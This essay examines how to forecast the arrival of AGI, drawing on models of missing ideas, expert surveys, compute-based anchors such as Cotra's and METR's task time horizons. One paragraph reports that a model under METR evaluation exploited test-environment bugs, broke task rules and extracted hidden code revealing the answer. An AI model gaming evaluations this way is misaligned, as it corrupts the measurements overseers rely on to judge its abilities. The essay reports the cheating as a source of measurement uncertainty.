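Researchers can search for all the missing ideas at once instead of one after another. If each idea takes ten years to find on average, this raises the chance of finding three within a decade from 8% to 25%, and the blended chance for the century from 73% to nearly 100%. If each takes fifty years, the blended chance stays at about 6% for the decade and rises from 32% to 44% for the century.

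But this gives the field more discoveries per year as well as a different order. If there are only enough researchers to find one idea every ten years in total, and those who finish with one idea move on to the rest, the odds are exactly the same as when the ideas are found in sequence. The odds depend on how many discoveries the field can make per year, not on which idea comes first.

A changing arrival rate affects the odds for the century more than the odds for the decade. Suppose the field starts at one idea per fifty years, but the rate doubles every twenty years because of more people and better tools. Compared with a constant rate, the blended chance within ten years rises only from 6% to 7%, while the chance within 74 years rises from 32% to 71%, because most of the extra discoveries come after the middle of the century.

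The rate may not rise. Davidson cites research on economic growth that found that the number of researchers grew exponentially during the 20th century while technology advanced at a roughly constant pace. If ideas become harder to find as a field matures, AI may need many more researchers just to keep finding them at the same rate. The number of researchers also can't grow by 11% a year forever.

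The number of missing ideas is the hardest part to defend. One, three and ten are only examples, and a forecaster who added thirty to the list would get lower odds. She should also revise her weights as time passes. If she assumes the faster rate of discovery and ten years pass without success, the weight on one missing idea would fall from a third to 16%, and the weight on ten would rise to 44%. Her chance of success in the next decade would fall only from 24% to 21%, because some of the ideas would probably have been found by then.

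Davidson found something similar when he modelled AGI as a sequence of steps of unknown difficulty. The yearly chance of reaching AGI began very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. After about fifty years of research, it was within a factor of two of the chance his simpler formula gave. By then all but one of the steps might have been finished, and he deliberately made no assumption about how many remained.

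The odds are much lower if the forecaster knows that several separate problems have remained unsolved since 1956. Davidson calculated them as of 2020, using Laplace's generous starting value for each problem. With one problem left, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20%, but with three it was 0.8%. By 2120 the figures were 61% and 22%. He warned that the calculation depends heavily on treating the problems as unrelated. Even if researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000 problems, that success would not raise the formula's odds for the last three. In practice, one discovery often helps with the next, so the true odds should be higher.

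Progress may also consist of many small ideas instead of a few big ones. Robin Hanson, an economist who used to work in AI, holds something close to this view. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks AI is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough to arrive without much warning. In a model with many small ideas, luck averages out and the date depends almost entirely on how many ideas are needed. If the field finds one a year on average and needs fifty, the chance of success within 74 years is over 99%. If it needs a hundred, the chance is below 1%. A forecaster could give a fairly narrow range of dates, but only if she knew the number needed quite accurately.

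### Counting the capabilities that remain

In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil tried to estimate the remaining progress by counting capabilities. They had worked on forecasts at the research group Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has invested in the company, interviewed them about why they expected a longer wait than most AI people in San Francisco did.

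Besiroglu counted a few big "unlocks" over the previous ten years or so, roughly one every three years. AI had learned to play complex games, then to use language, and then to do abstract reasoning, mathematics and coding. He suggested that AI might still need the ability to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and understand images and other media as well as a person does.

If all three are missing and unlocks keep arriving every three years on average, the average wait is nine years, and the Erlang distribution gives a 65% chance of getting all three within ten. But Erdil did not expect AI to be able to do everything in a remote worker's job until about 2045. Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier.

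They based their later dates on computing power. Each past unlock had coincided with roughly a thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. They thought it could grow another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of the world's output. If each unlock still required a thousandfold increase, that would be enough for one more, but not for three. The forecast therefore depends on whether unlocks require a certain number of years or a certain amount of computing power, and the two had risen together throughout the period they studied.

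Patel objected that recent advances had taken little extra computing power. Turning a language model into a useful chatbot took about 1% more, and teaching models to reason also seemed to have taken a small share of the total. He asked why teaching them to act independently on a computer should be different, now that there are language models to build on. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight, and that in 2015 it would have seemed insurmountable because it depended on years of work on hardware, data and efficiency. Erdil added that people had once been just as impressed by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, but attempts to extend it to mathematics hadn't worked very well.

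Patel is right that what the last step required is evidence of how fast the next one could be, but Besiroglu is also right that nobody should count only the last step. We can't tell from either argument whether language models are more like a foundation or more like AlphaZero.

The count of unlocks is rather arbitrary, since chess, Go and the video game Dota could be one unlock or three. Dividing everything more finely needn't change the average wait, because it raises both the past rate and the number remaining. The larger problem is that Besiroglu named the past unlocks after seeing which ones worked, and had to guess the future ones from what AI was visibly bad at in 2025. Some weaknesses may share a single solution, while others won't be noticeable until the obvious ones are solved.

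*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If they were solved at an average rate of one per decade, there would be a 75% chance of solving all six within 74 years but less than a 0.1% chance within ten. The post itself gives no rate, on the grounds that progress in basic science is hard to predict.

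Besiroglu said he would change his mind if an AI could download an unfamiliar new game and finish it without having seen any guides, or if OpenAI earned $500 billion a year. He set the figure that high because he already expected that OpenAI might reach $100 billion. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached an annual revenue rate of $100 billion, so the revenue test is still far from met.

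### Measuring the distance instead

Hanson asks how far researchers have already come, which avoids counting the missing ideas. In 2012 he went to a conference on uncertainty in AI, a field he had worked in two decades earlier. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in those twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

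Over the next five years Hanson put the same question to experts in other parts of AI. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for representing knowledge. Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. In constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules), Boi Faltings said programs had already passed human level twenty years earlier, while Henry Kautz said they were at human level then and had since passed it. Hanson asked people to judge each area as researchers had defined it at the start, so that they wouldn't choose only the parts where AI had done well.

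At 5% every twenty years, covering the whole distance to human-level AI (HLAI) takes 400 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated each expert's estimate this way and found a median wait of 372 years from 2020. In 2016, the group also asked machine-learning researchers a similar question, and their answers implied a wait of only 36 years.

Much of the difference seems to come from experience. Among the 2016 researchers, those with less than ten years in their area gave answers that implied 24 years, while those with at least ten years implied 86. Those with at least twenty years, the closest match to Hanson's experts, implied 142, but there were only eight of them. Veterans may have a better sense of how slow progress can be, or they may be averaging in many slow years that newcomers didn't experience, from before the recent advances.

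The calculation depends on progress continuing at its average past speed, but 67% of the 2016 researchers said that progress was accelerating in their area. Over such long periods, even modest acceleration greatly shortens the time needed. If a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years and its speed doubles every twenty years, it will cover the remaining 95% in 68 years instead of 380.

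AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI will arrive when the median area reaches human level. Some areas may matter much more than others, and one method can advance several at once. Language processing is an example of both. At the pace Cardie described in 2013, it would have reached human level in about 2093. Ten years later, language models were writing essays and passing the bar exam. They still made mistakes no competent person would, so whether they had reached human level is debatable, but they had clearly covered more than another 10% of the distance.

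Hanson's question also requires experts to know what human-level ability involves. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, argues that people learn more of what it involves as AI masters each challenge, so the goal seems to move further away. An expert who said 5% in 2012 might say 5% again after a decade of real progress, because she had discovered how much her first estimate had left out.

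## Can measured trends stand in for unknown ideas?

Some forecasters extrapolate something measurable, such as computing power, which engineers have plotted for decades, or the length of task that an AI system can do. They think the trend is a good enough guide to the arrival of ideas, which nobody can plot, because they assume that researchers will keep finding ideas as they did while the trend was rising. McCarthy rejected this approach when he said that AI has no Moore's law.

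### Computers and brains

Hans Moravec made one of the best-known early calculations of this kind in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He started with the retina because scientists understood fairly well what it does. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so a computer needs a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

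Ray Kurzweil counted the brain's connections instead in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, but if computers double in speed every eighteen months, they become 200 times faster in less than twelve years. Even a very large error in the target therefore moves a forecast based on exponential growth by only a decade or so.

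The hardware forecasts held up well. By about 2022, gaming cards that cost less than $2,000 could do roughly 10^14 operations per second. But both men needed a further assumption to get from fast computers to intelligent ones. Moravec thought that a shortage of cheap computing power had held AI researchers back and that the programs would follow once they had it. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's design from detailed scans, but that approach contributed little to the language models that arrived instead. He later predicted that a "singularity", when superintelligent AI transforms the world, would come in 2045, and he stands by that date in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*.

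Supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure by 2005 without anyone building an intelligent machine. Moravec could fairly reply that hardly anyone was using them for AI, since their owners mostly ran scientific and military simulations. Still, having fast enough computers was not sufficient, because nobody knew what program to run.

### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, has kept to much the same forecast for longer than almost anyone. He explained its origin to Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. After reading Kurzweil's book in about 2001, he came to believe that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could exploit both more valuable, so researchers would have a growing incentive to look for them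 and would probably succeed. He also worked out that in the 2020s researchers could train a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and guessed that this would eventually lead to AGI.

He gives a reason to expect the missing ideas at a certain time without describing them, much as MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that people would move a boulder more easily.

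In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the end of 2009, Legg wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean of his distribution, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted a supercomputer capable of 10^18 operations per second by 2020, but none officially reached that speed until 2022.

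For the algorithms, he listed several lines of research, including deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning) and slow feature analysis. He guessed that within ten years these would produce learned models that could do the job of the brain's cortex. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared within that period but was not on his list. He was right that researchers would find a learning method that worked at very large scale, though he could not have said which.

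Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, asked how Legg could be 90% sure of such a narrow window when equally qualified people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AI and computing trends together gave similar dates, but admitted that he had quite likely selected for agreement. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance of a date after 2050, a much longer tail than in his post.

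His shorter-term prediction is easier to check. At the end of 2011, he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm, is probably the closest match. It appeared in 2022, more than two years later than he predicted.

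In the same 2011 post, which Patel read out to him, Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates) with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. Those two numbers determine the curve, which puts about half the probability before the end of 2026. Someone who had adopted this forecast in 2011 and since learned only that AGI had not arrived would now have a median year of about 2031 and would give AGI about a one in four chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

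Legg himself has moved in the opposite direction. He now forecasts "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, from December 2025. He expects full AGI, which would include exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In replies that November he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and then at 65%, which taken literally left little more than a year for it to arrive.

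Legg's forecast date has stayed the same for over fifteen years, but his reasons for it must have changed. The passage of time alone should have lowered his odds for 2028 to about 25%, so he needs recent progress to bring them up to 65%. When Patel asked what the reason would be if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Legg couldn't name one. He said all the problems he could see looked solvable with some years of research, and that unexpected ones often turn up.

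### Cotra's calculation

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to work out how much computing power machine intelligence would need, which Legg had not done. She asked when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She first asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, a person has done about 10^24 by around age thirty. This was her lowest anchor, and her highest was 10^41, an estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. The estimates she trusted most lay in between and were based on how much training a neural network comparable to a brain would need. They depended on how long the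 network had to act before learning whether it had done well, which might be seconds or years.

Cotra put 65% of her probability on the three versions of the neural network estimate, 5% on the human lifetime, 10% on evolution and 10% on an estimate based on genome size. She left the last 10% for the possibility that none of these anchors would be enough.

Next she projected how the requirement would shrink and how much computing power a developer could buy:

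| Quantity | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Operations needed, given better algorithms | Halve every two to three years |
| Price of computing power | Halves every two and a half years |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years up to 1% of US output |

If algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, the three trends together multiply what a developer can achieve by about 2.5 each year. A tenfold gain takes two and a half years while spending is growing, and about four years once spending reaches its limit.

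Cotra calculated the chance that training would first become affordable in a given year by measuring how much more of the distribution a developer could afford that year. Suppose a developer can afford the equivalent of 10^30 operations by the end of one year and 2.5 times as many by the end of the next. If 3% of the probability lies between those two amounts, the chance that training becomes affordable in the second year is 3%. Adding up the yearly chances gave her a median of about 2050.

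In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. One of her reasons was that AI able to automate most AI research would already be transformative, and this was an easier target than she had pictured before. She had also come to think it more likely that a network could learn what it needed from short tasks with quick feedback, which would require far less computing power.

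### What if the method changes?

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computing power so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected machine intelligence to come from methods not yet invented, and saw no reason they should need the computing power Cotra had calculated for the methods of 2020.

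Cotra's calculation accounts for new ideas only as better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations needed at a steady rate. A conceptual breakthrough is different because, without it, no affordable number of operations is enough. Her report comes closest to covering this case with the 10% probability she gave to all her anchors failing.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, replied within weeks in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He used Cotra's report as a loose bound on how late transformative AI was likely to come, not as an estimate of the year. If new methods need less computing power than the old ones, as Yudkowsky expected, transformative AI would come sooner, so his objection suggests that Cotra's median is too late but doesn't weaken the case for this century. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky, who expected an earlier date, but it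 doesn't answer McCarthy, who thought that the methods might be missing altogether, in which case falling computing prices wouldn't limit how long they take to find.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already come closer to answering McCarthy in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). Birds are extremely complicated and nobody in 1900 fully understood how they fly, yet inventors built working aeroplanes soon after engines became light and powerful enough. They also needed some ideas, especially about control, but once the engines existed, many people looked for those ideas and found them quickly. If intelligence is like flight, computing power plays the role of the engine. Fusion is a counterexample, though, because increasingly powerful equipment has not been enough.

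### Many small steps or a few large ones?

Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve at a steady rate, and this has turned out to be her weakest assumption. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had estimated how much less computing power a program needed to match an image-recognition network from 2012. Cotra assumed slower progress than they had found. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) and found a faster rate. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the rate was higher still.

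| Estimate | Time for the computing power needed to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 2 to 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 8 months (range 5 to 14) | 2.8 times (range 1.8 to 5.3) |
| Amodei's guess | 6 months | 4 times |

With a halving time of eight months and Cotra's other assumptions unchanged, the combined yearly gain rises from a factor of about 2.5 to more than 5. A gap of ten orders of magnitude would then take about 14 years to close instead of 26, before allowing for the limit on spending.

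These figures are all averages, so they can't show whether the progress came from hundreds of small improvements or one large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other research suggested that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold gain, which made the total less than a hundredfold.

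Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers. When the team trained both at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. It was modest at small scale but enormous when extrapolated to the largest models of 2023. Including this effect, the team could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times, most of it from the switch to transformers. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data also mattered more at large scale.

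If an idea's benefit grows with computing power, and computing power grows steadily, then a single idea from 2017 can produce smooth improvement for years. A smooth curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress comes in small steps. This dependence on computing power also means that Cotra's trends are not separate. If developers stopped building larger models, much of the measured progress in algorithms would stop too.

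If one idea produced most of the progress, we have very little information about how often such ideas come. With a single event in eleven years, the usual 95% interval for the rate runs from one every two years to one every 430 years, which is about as vague as McCarthy's estimate of five to five hundred years.

Gundlach and colleagues' result also partly supports Legg. On the small computers of the 1990s, a researcher who tried something like a transformer might have seen little reason to prefer it. The idea became useful once there was enough computing power to exploit it, which is the incentive Legg described in his interview. His argument explains why people look for such ideas, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find the next one.

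The result has limits. The team estimated the transformer's advantage at the largest scale by extrapolating from much smaller models, and their total is still only about a third of the 22,000 they set out to explain. The study covers only how efficiently a model learns to predict text, so it excludes later gains from training models to reason or use a computer.

### METR's time horizon

Computing power is an input, so a forecaster who relies on it has to guess what capabilities it will produce. METR's time horizon measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it together with a set of tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning, on which skilled people had been timed.

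METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate an AI system's 50% time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the system on all the tasks, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. If a system completes nearly every five-minute task, about half of the four-hour tasks and hardly any that take a week, its horizon is about four hours. Those four hours are the human expert's time, and the system may finish in minutes. It also fails about half the tasks of that length, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone could trust it with four hours of work.

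Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 200 days over the full series but 89 days for systems released since 2024. The writer Dror Poleg, whose chart runs to April 2026, reports a later METR fit of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023.

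These rates give very different forecasts. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take between seven and eight more doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that would happen in late 2027, and at 200 days, in early 2030. Even people who study the measure closely have trouble choosing between the rates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, only slightly above what the long-run trend implied. When the 12-hour estimate arrived weeks later, Cotra, who was by then working at METR, already considered her forecast much too conservative.

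METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The set grew to 228 in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. Once a system completes most of those 31, a handful of failures determines where its success curve crosses 50%. Cotra adds that METR has often had to estimate how long people take on the longest tasks instead of timing them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

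Cheating makes the figures even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs with cheating.

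*How to game the METR plot* questions the smoothness of the trend. It argues that with so few tasks of the relevant length and an assumed S-shaped curve, a new system that solves just one more task will almost certainly appear to continue the exponential trend. METR also tends to measure only systems that it expects to push the frontier. This criticism is a good reason not to read much into how neatly the points line up. But no choice of curve could have produced the growth from minutes to hours if the systems had not learned to do longer tasks.

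METR returned to the problem in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked the systems to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

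Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and much of mathematics. A computer can't check whether a research direction is promising, or can do so only after years. Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that AI lags on messy research work.

### How a trend line would fail

A trend line already reflects the ideas that people found while it was rising. Since 2019, researchers have learned to use human feedback to turn language models into assistants, and to train the models to reason at length before they answer. The first widely known reasoning model appeared in 2024, around the time the time horizon began to grow faster. Someone who extends the line is therefore assuming that new ideas will keep coming, and that they will be as useful as those found during a rather short and unusually productive period.

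If a needed idea failed to come, the trend line should flatten, but forecasters might not notice for a while. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about twelve times the lower end, a gap equal to eleven months of progress at the fast rate, so a half-year stall could easily go undetected.

A new idea can also make forecasts based on trends too pessimistic. For example, fission made atomic power more feasible than the energy yields from proton beams had suggested.

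A measured trend could keep rising without machine intelligence arriving, because the tasks being measured never included the missing ability. This failure would be the hardest to spot. Chess ratings, for example, were a good guide to when a program would beat the world champion, but not to when machines would have the general intelligence that early researchers expected to come with that win.

METR's results on judgement could be an early sign of this kind of failure, or they could mean only that judgement is a few years behind coding, since developers have put most of their training into tasks with checkable answers. Repeating the open-ended tests on later systems should help to distinguish these explanations. If the scores start to climb as the coding scores once did, judgement was only lagging, but if they stay flat while coding horizons double several more times, a missing idea will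 seem much more likely.

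## Does machine intelligence still need new ideas?

Researchers looking at the same AI systems disagree about whether more training will remove the remaining weaknesses. Those who agree with McCarthy that something fundamental is missing can cite a survey. In 2024 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, set up a panel to report on where the field was going. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the panel had 24 members and surveyed 475 researchers. 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Decoder's coverage of the survey listed long-term planning, continual learning and understanding the real world as weak points of AI systems at the time.

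The 76% comes from a question about scaling, though people often cite it as the share of AI researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough. A researcher who expects AGI to come from larger models and many modest improvements could also answer "unlikely" without thinking a conceptual breakthrough is needed.

The respondents also weren't typical of the people who build the largest models. AAAI (2025) reports that 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Nearly 62% of those who answered a question on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques, the explicit rules and logic that McCarthy favoured, would have to make up at least half of the methods behind human-level reasoning. Respondents could skip topics, and just over 55% chose the one on reasoning, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

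The Cybernews poll of October 2026 included a question closer to McCarthy's claim, and only a narrow majority of respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental discovery. The two samples differ too much to show that opinion has shifted.

### What the doubters think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the missing piece is an understanding of the physical world. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, he said that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026). In a talk in Seoul the following month, he said this was because the models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). A teenager, by contrast, can learn to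 drive with very little practice.

LeCun's alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, is supposed to learn an internal representation of its surroundings and predict how they will change, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting the next word. Whether machine intelligence needs this depends partly on the milestone being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so a system might meet it and still be unable to drive.

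Other doubters are more concerned with how the models learn. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He complained that the models couldn't learn continually or remember what someone had told them, and weren't good enough at using a computer or at handling images and other media. He considered these problems difficult but solvable, so his doubts are more about timing than about the whole approach.

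A month later, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in an interview that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an "age of research" had now returned. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for ten thousand hours and wins contests, but goes on to a less impressive career than a student who practised for a hundred. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

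Gary Marcus doubts that the models will ever be reliable on unfamiliar problems. In a lecture that R&D World describes, he said that neural networks often go wrong on things unlike those they were trained on, a problem he had written about in 1998. He thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, so he wants systems that combine several methods. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he wrote that AGI isn't close and won't arrive this decade.

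Marcus also argued in the lecture that the gains from scaling had begun to run out, citing two disappointing models of 2025, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. That argument looks weaker after the progress of 2026. His older argument about unfamiliar problems has held up better, and it doesn't depend on whether scaling continues to help.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a model's success on known tasks tells us little about how many ideas are still missing. His argument doesn't depend on any particular weakness in the models. When a person passes a law exam, we infer that she can do many other things, because people need broad abilities to pass one. A model trained on an enormous record of human work may pass in some other way, so we can't make the same inference. This seems right, but by the same reasoning a model's failure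 doesn't show that many ideas are missing, so the argument is a better reason to widen a forecast than to move it later.

### The case for current methods

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds nearly the opposite view. R&D World quotes him in the spring of 2026 as saying he was "basically 70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years and thought it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years, which means by January 2028.

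Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but by AGI he meant an agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Brockman's percentage has the same problem as the fractions of progress that Hanson collected, since nobody knows how hard the last 20% or 30% will be. A better argument for current methods is that they keep overcoming limits that critics have announced. In early 2025 people worried that developers would run out of training data and that progress was slowing. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that developers had been able to get more out of the existing designs and data. Karpathy's list of weaknesses in October 2025 included using a computer. Less than a year later, OpenAI's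 *GPT-6 Astra* advertised the company's new model as the best in the world at it. Researchers haven't agreed on a new idea that explains either change.

The other limits may not all be overcome in the same way. Developers work on the weaknesses that look easiest to fix, so the ones that remain are likely to be harder. Learning after deployment has been on nearly every list of these limits since 2025. A company can retrain a model or let it keep notes, but the model doesn't routinely get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee would.

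Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe that larger data centres will pay off, and both are expected to sell shares to the public. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing the alternative he recommends. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which has far less computing power than its largest rivals and so benefits if research matters more than scale. Marcus once sold an AI company to Uber, and much of his reputation now rests on his criticism of language models. Even the academics in the AAAI survey have an interest, since few of them can afford to train a large model but they can contribute new ideas. These interests are a reason to give more weight to test results than to statements from either side, though they don't make anyone wrong.

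### Hassabis between the two sides

Hassabis accepts much of what both sides believe. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI would probably need "one or two" more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He was also sure that large models like today's would be a key component, and he rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end. In an interview that April, he still listed continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

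His forecast moved much faster than his list:

| When he spoke | What he said | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Five to ten years | About 2031 to 2036 |
| About April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By about 2031 |
| Late spring 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

The middle of his range moved about four years closer in ten months, but some of that shift may not reflect a change of mind. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he described the April forecast as unchanged since 2010, which is hard to reconcile with what he had said in January. The Free Press Journal notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. According to Tom's Guide, he has admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make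 governments and economists take the technology more seriously.

His published remarks don't support the explanation that he loosened his definition of AGI. In January he said that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity to produce something like general relativity, as well as physical skills. In October he was still using Einstein as the standard.

So he probably expects the missing ideas to arrive sooner. Suppose two are missing and the field has to find them one after the other. It would need to find one every four and a half years on average to have even odds of finding both within seven and a half years, the middle of his earlier range. To have even odds within two and a half years, it would need to find one every year and a half. He could believe that the rate has tripled, or that researchers have already made a good deal of progress on both ideas. He points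 to better agents as a reason for his confidence, but agents that complete longer tasks aren't direct evidence for either belief.

Marcus agrees with the January definition and forecast, and thinks the later forecasts contradict the January one. They do differ, and a forecaster should change his mind when the evidence changes, but Hassabis hasn't named a missing piece that someone has since supplied.

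### ARC-AGI as a test case

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, regards intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it already has. He thought scaling couldn't provide this ability, and he built a test for it. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the test, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In about 2024, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models were drawing money and attention away from other approaches (retold by Afifi-Sabet in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He too has a commercial stake, since he co-founded Ndea in 2025 to pursue a different approach.

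In the first two versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it.

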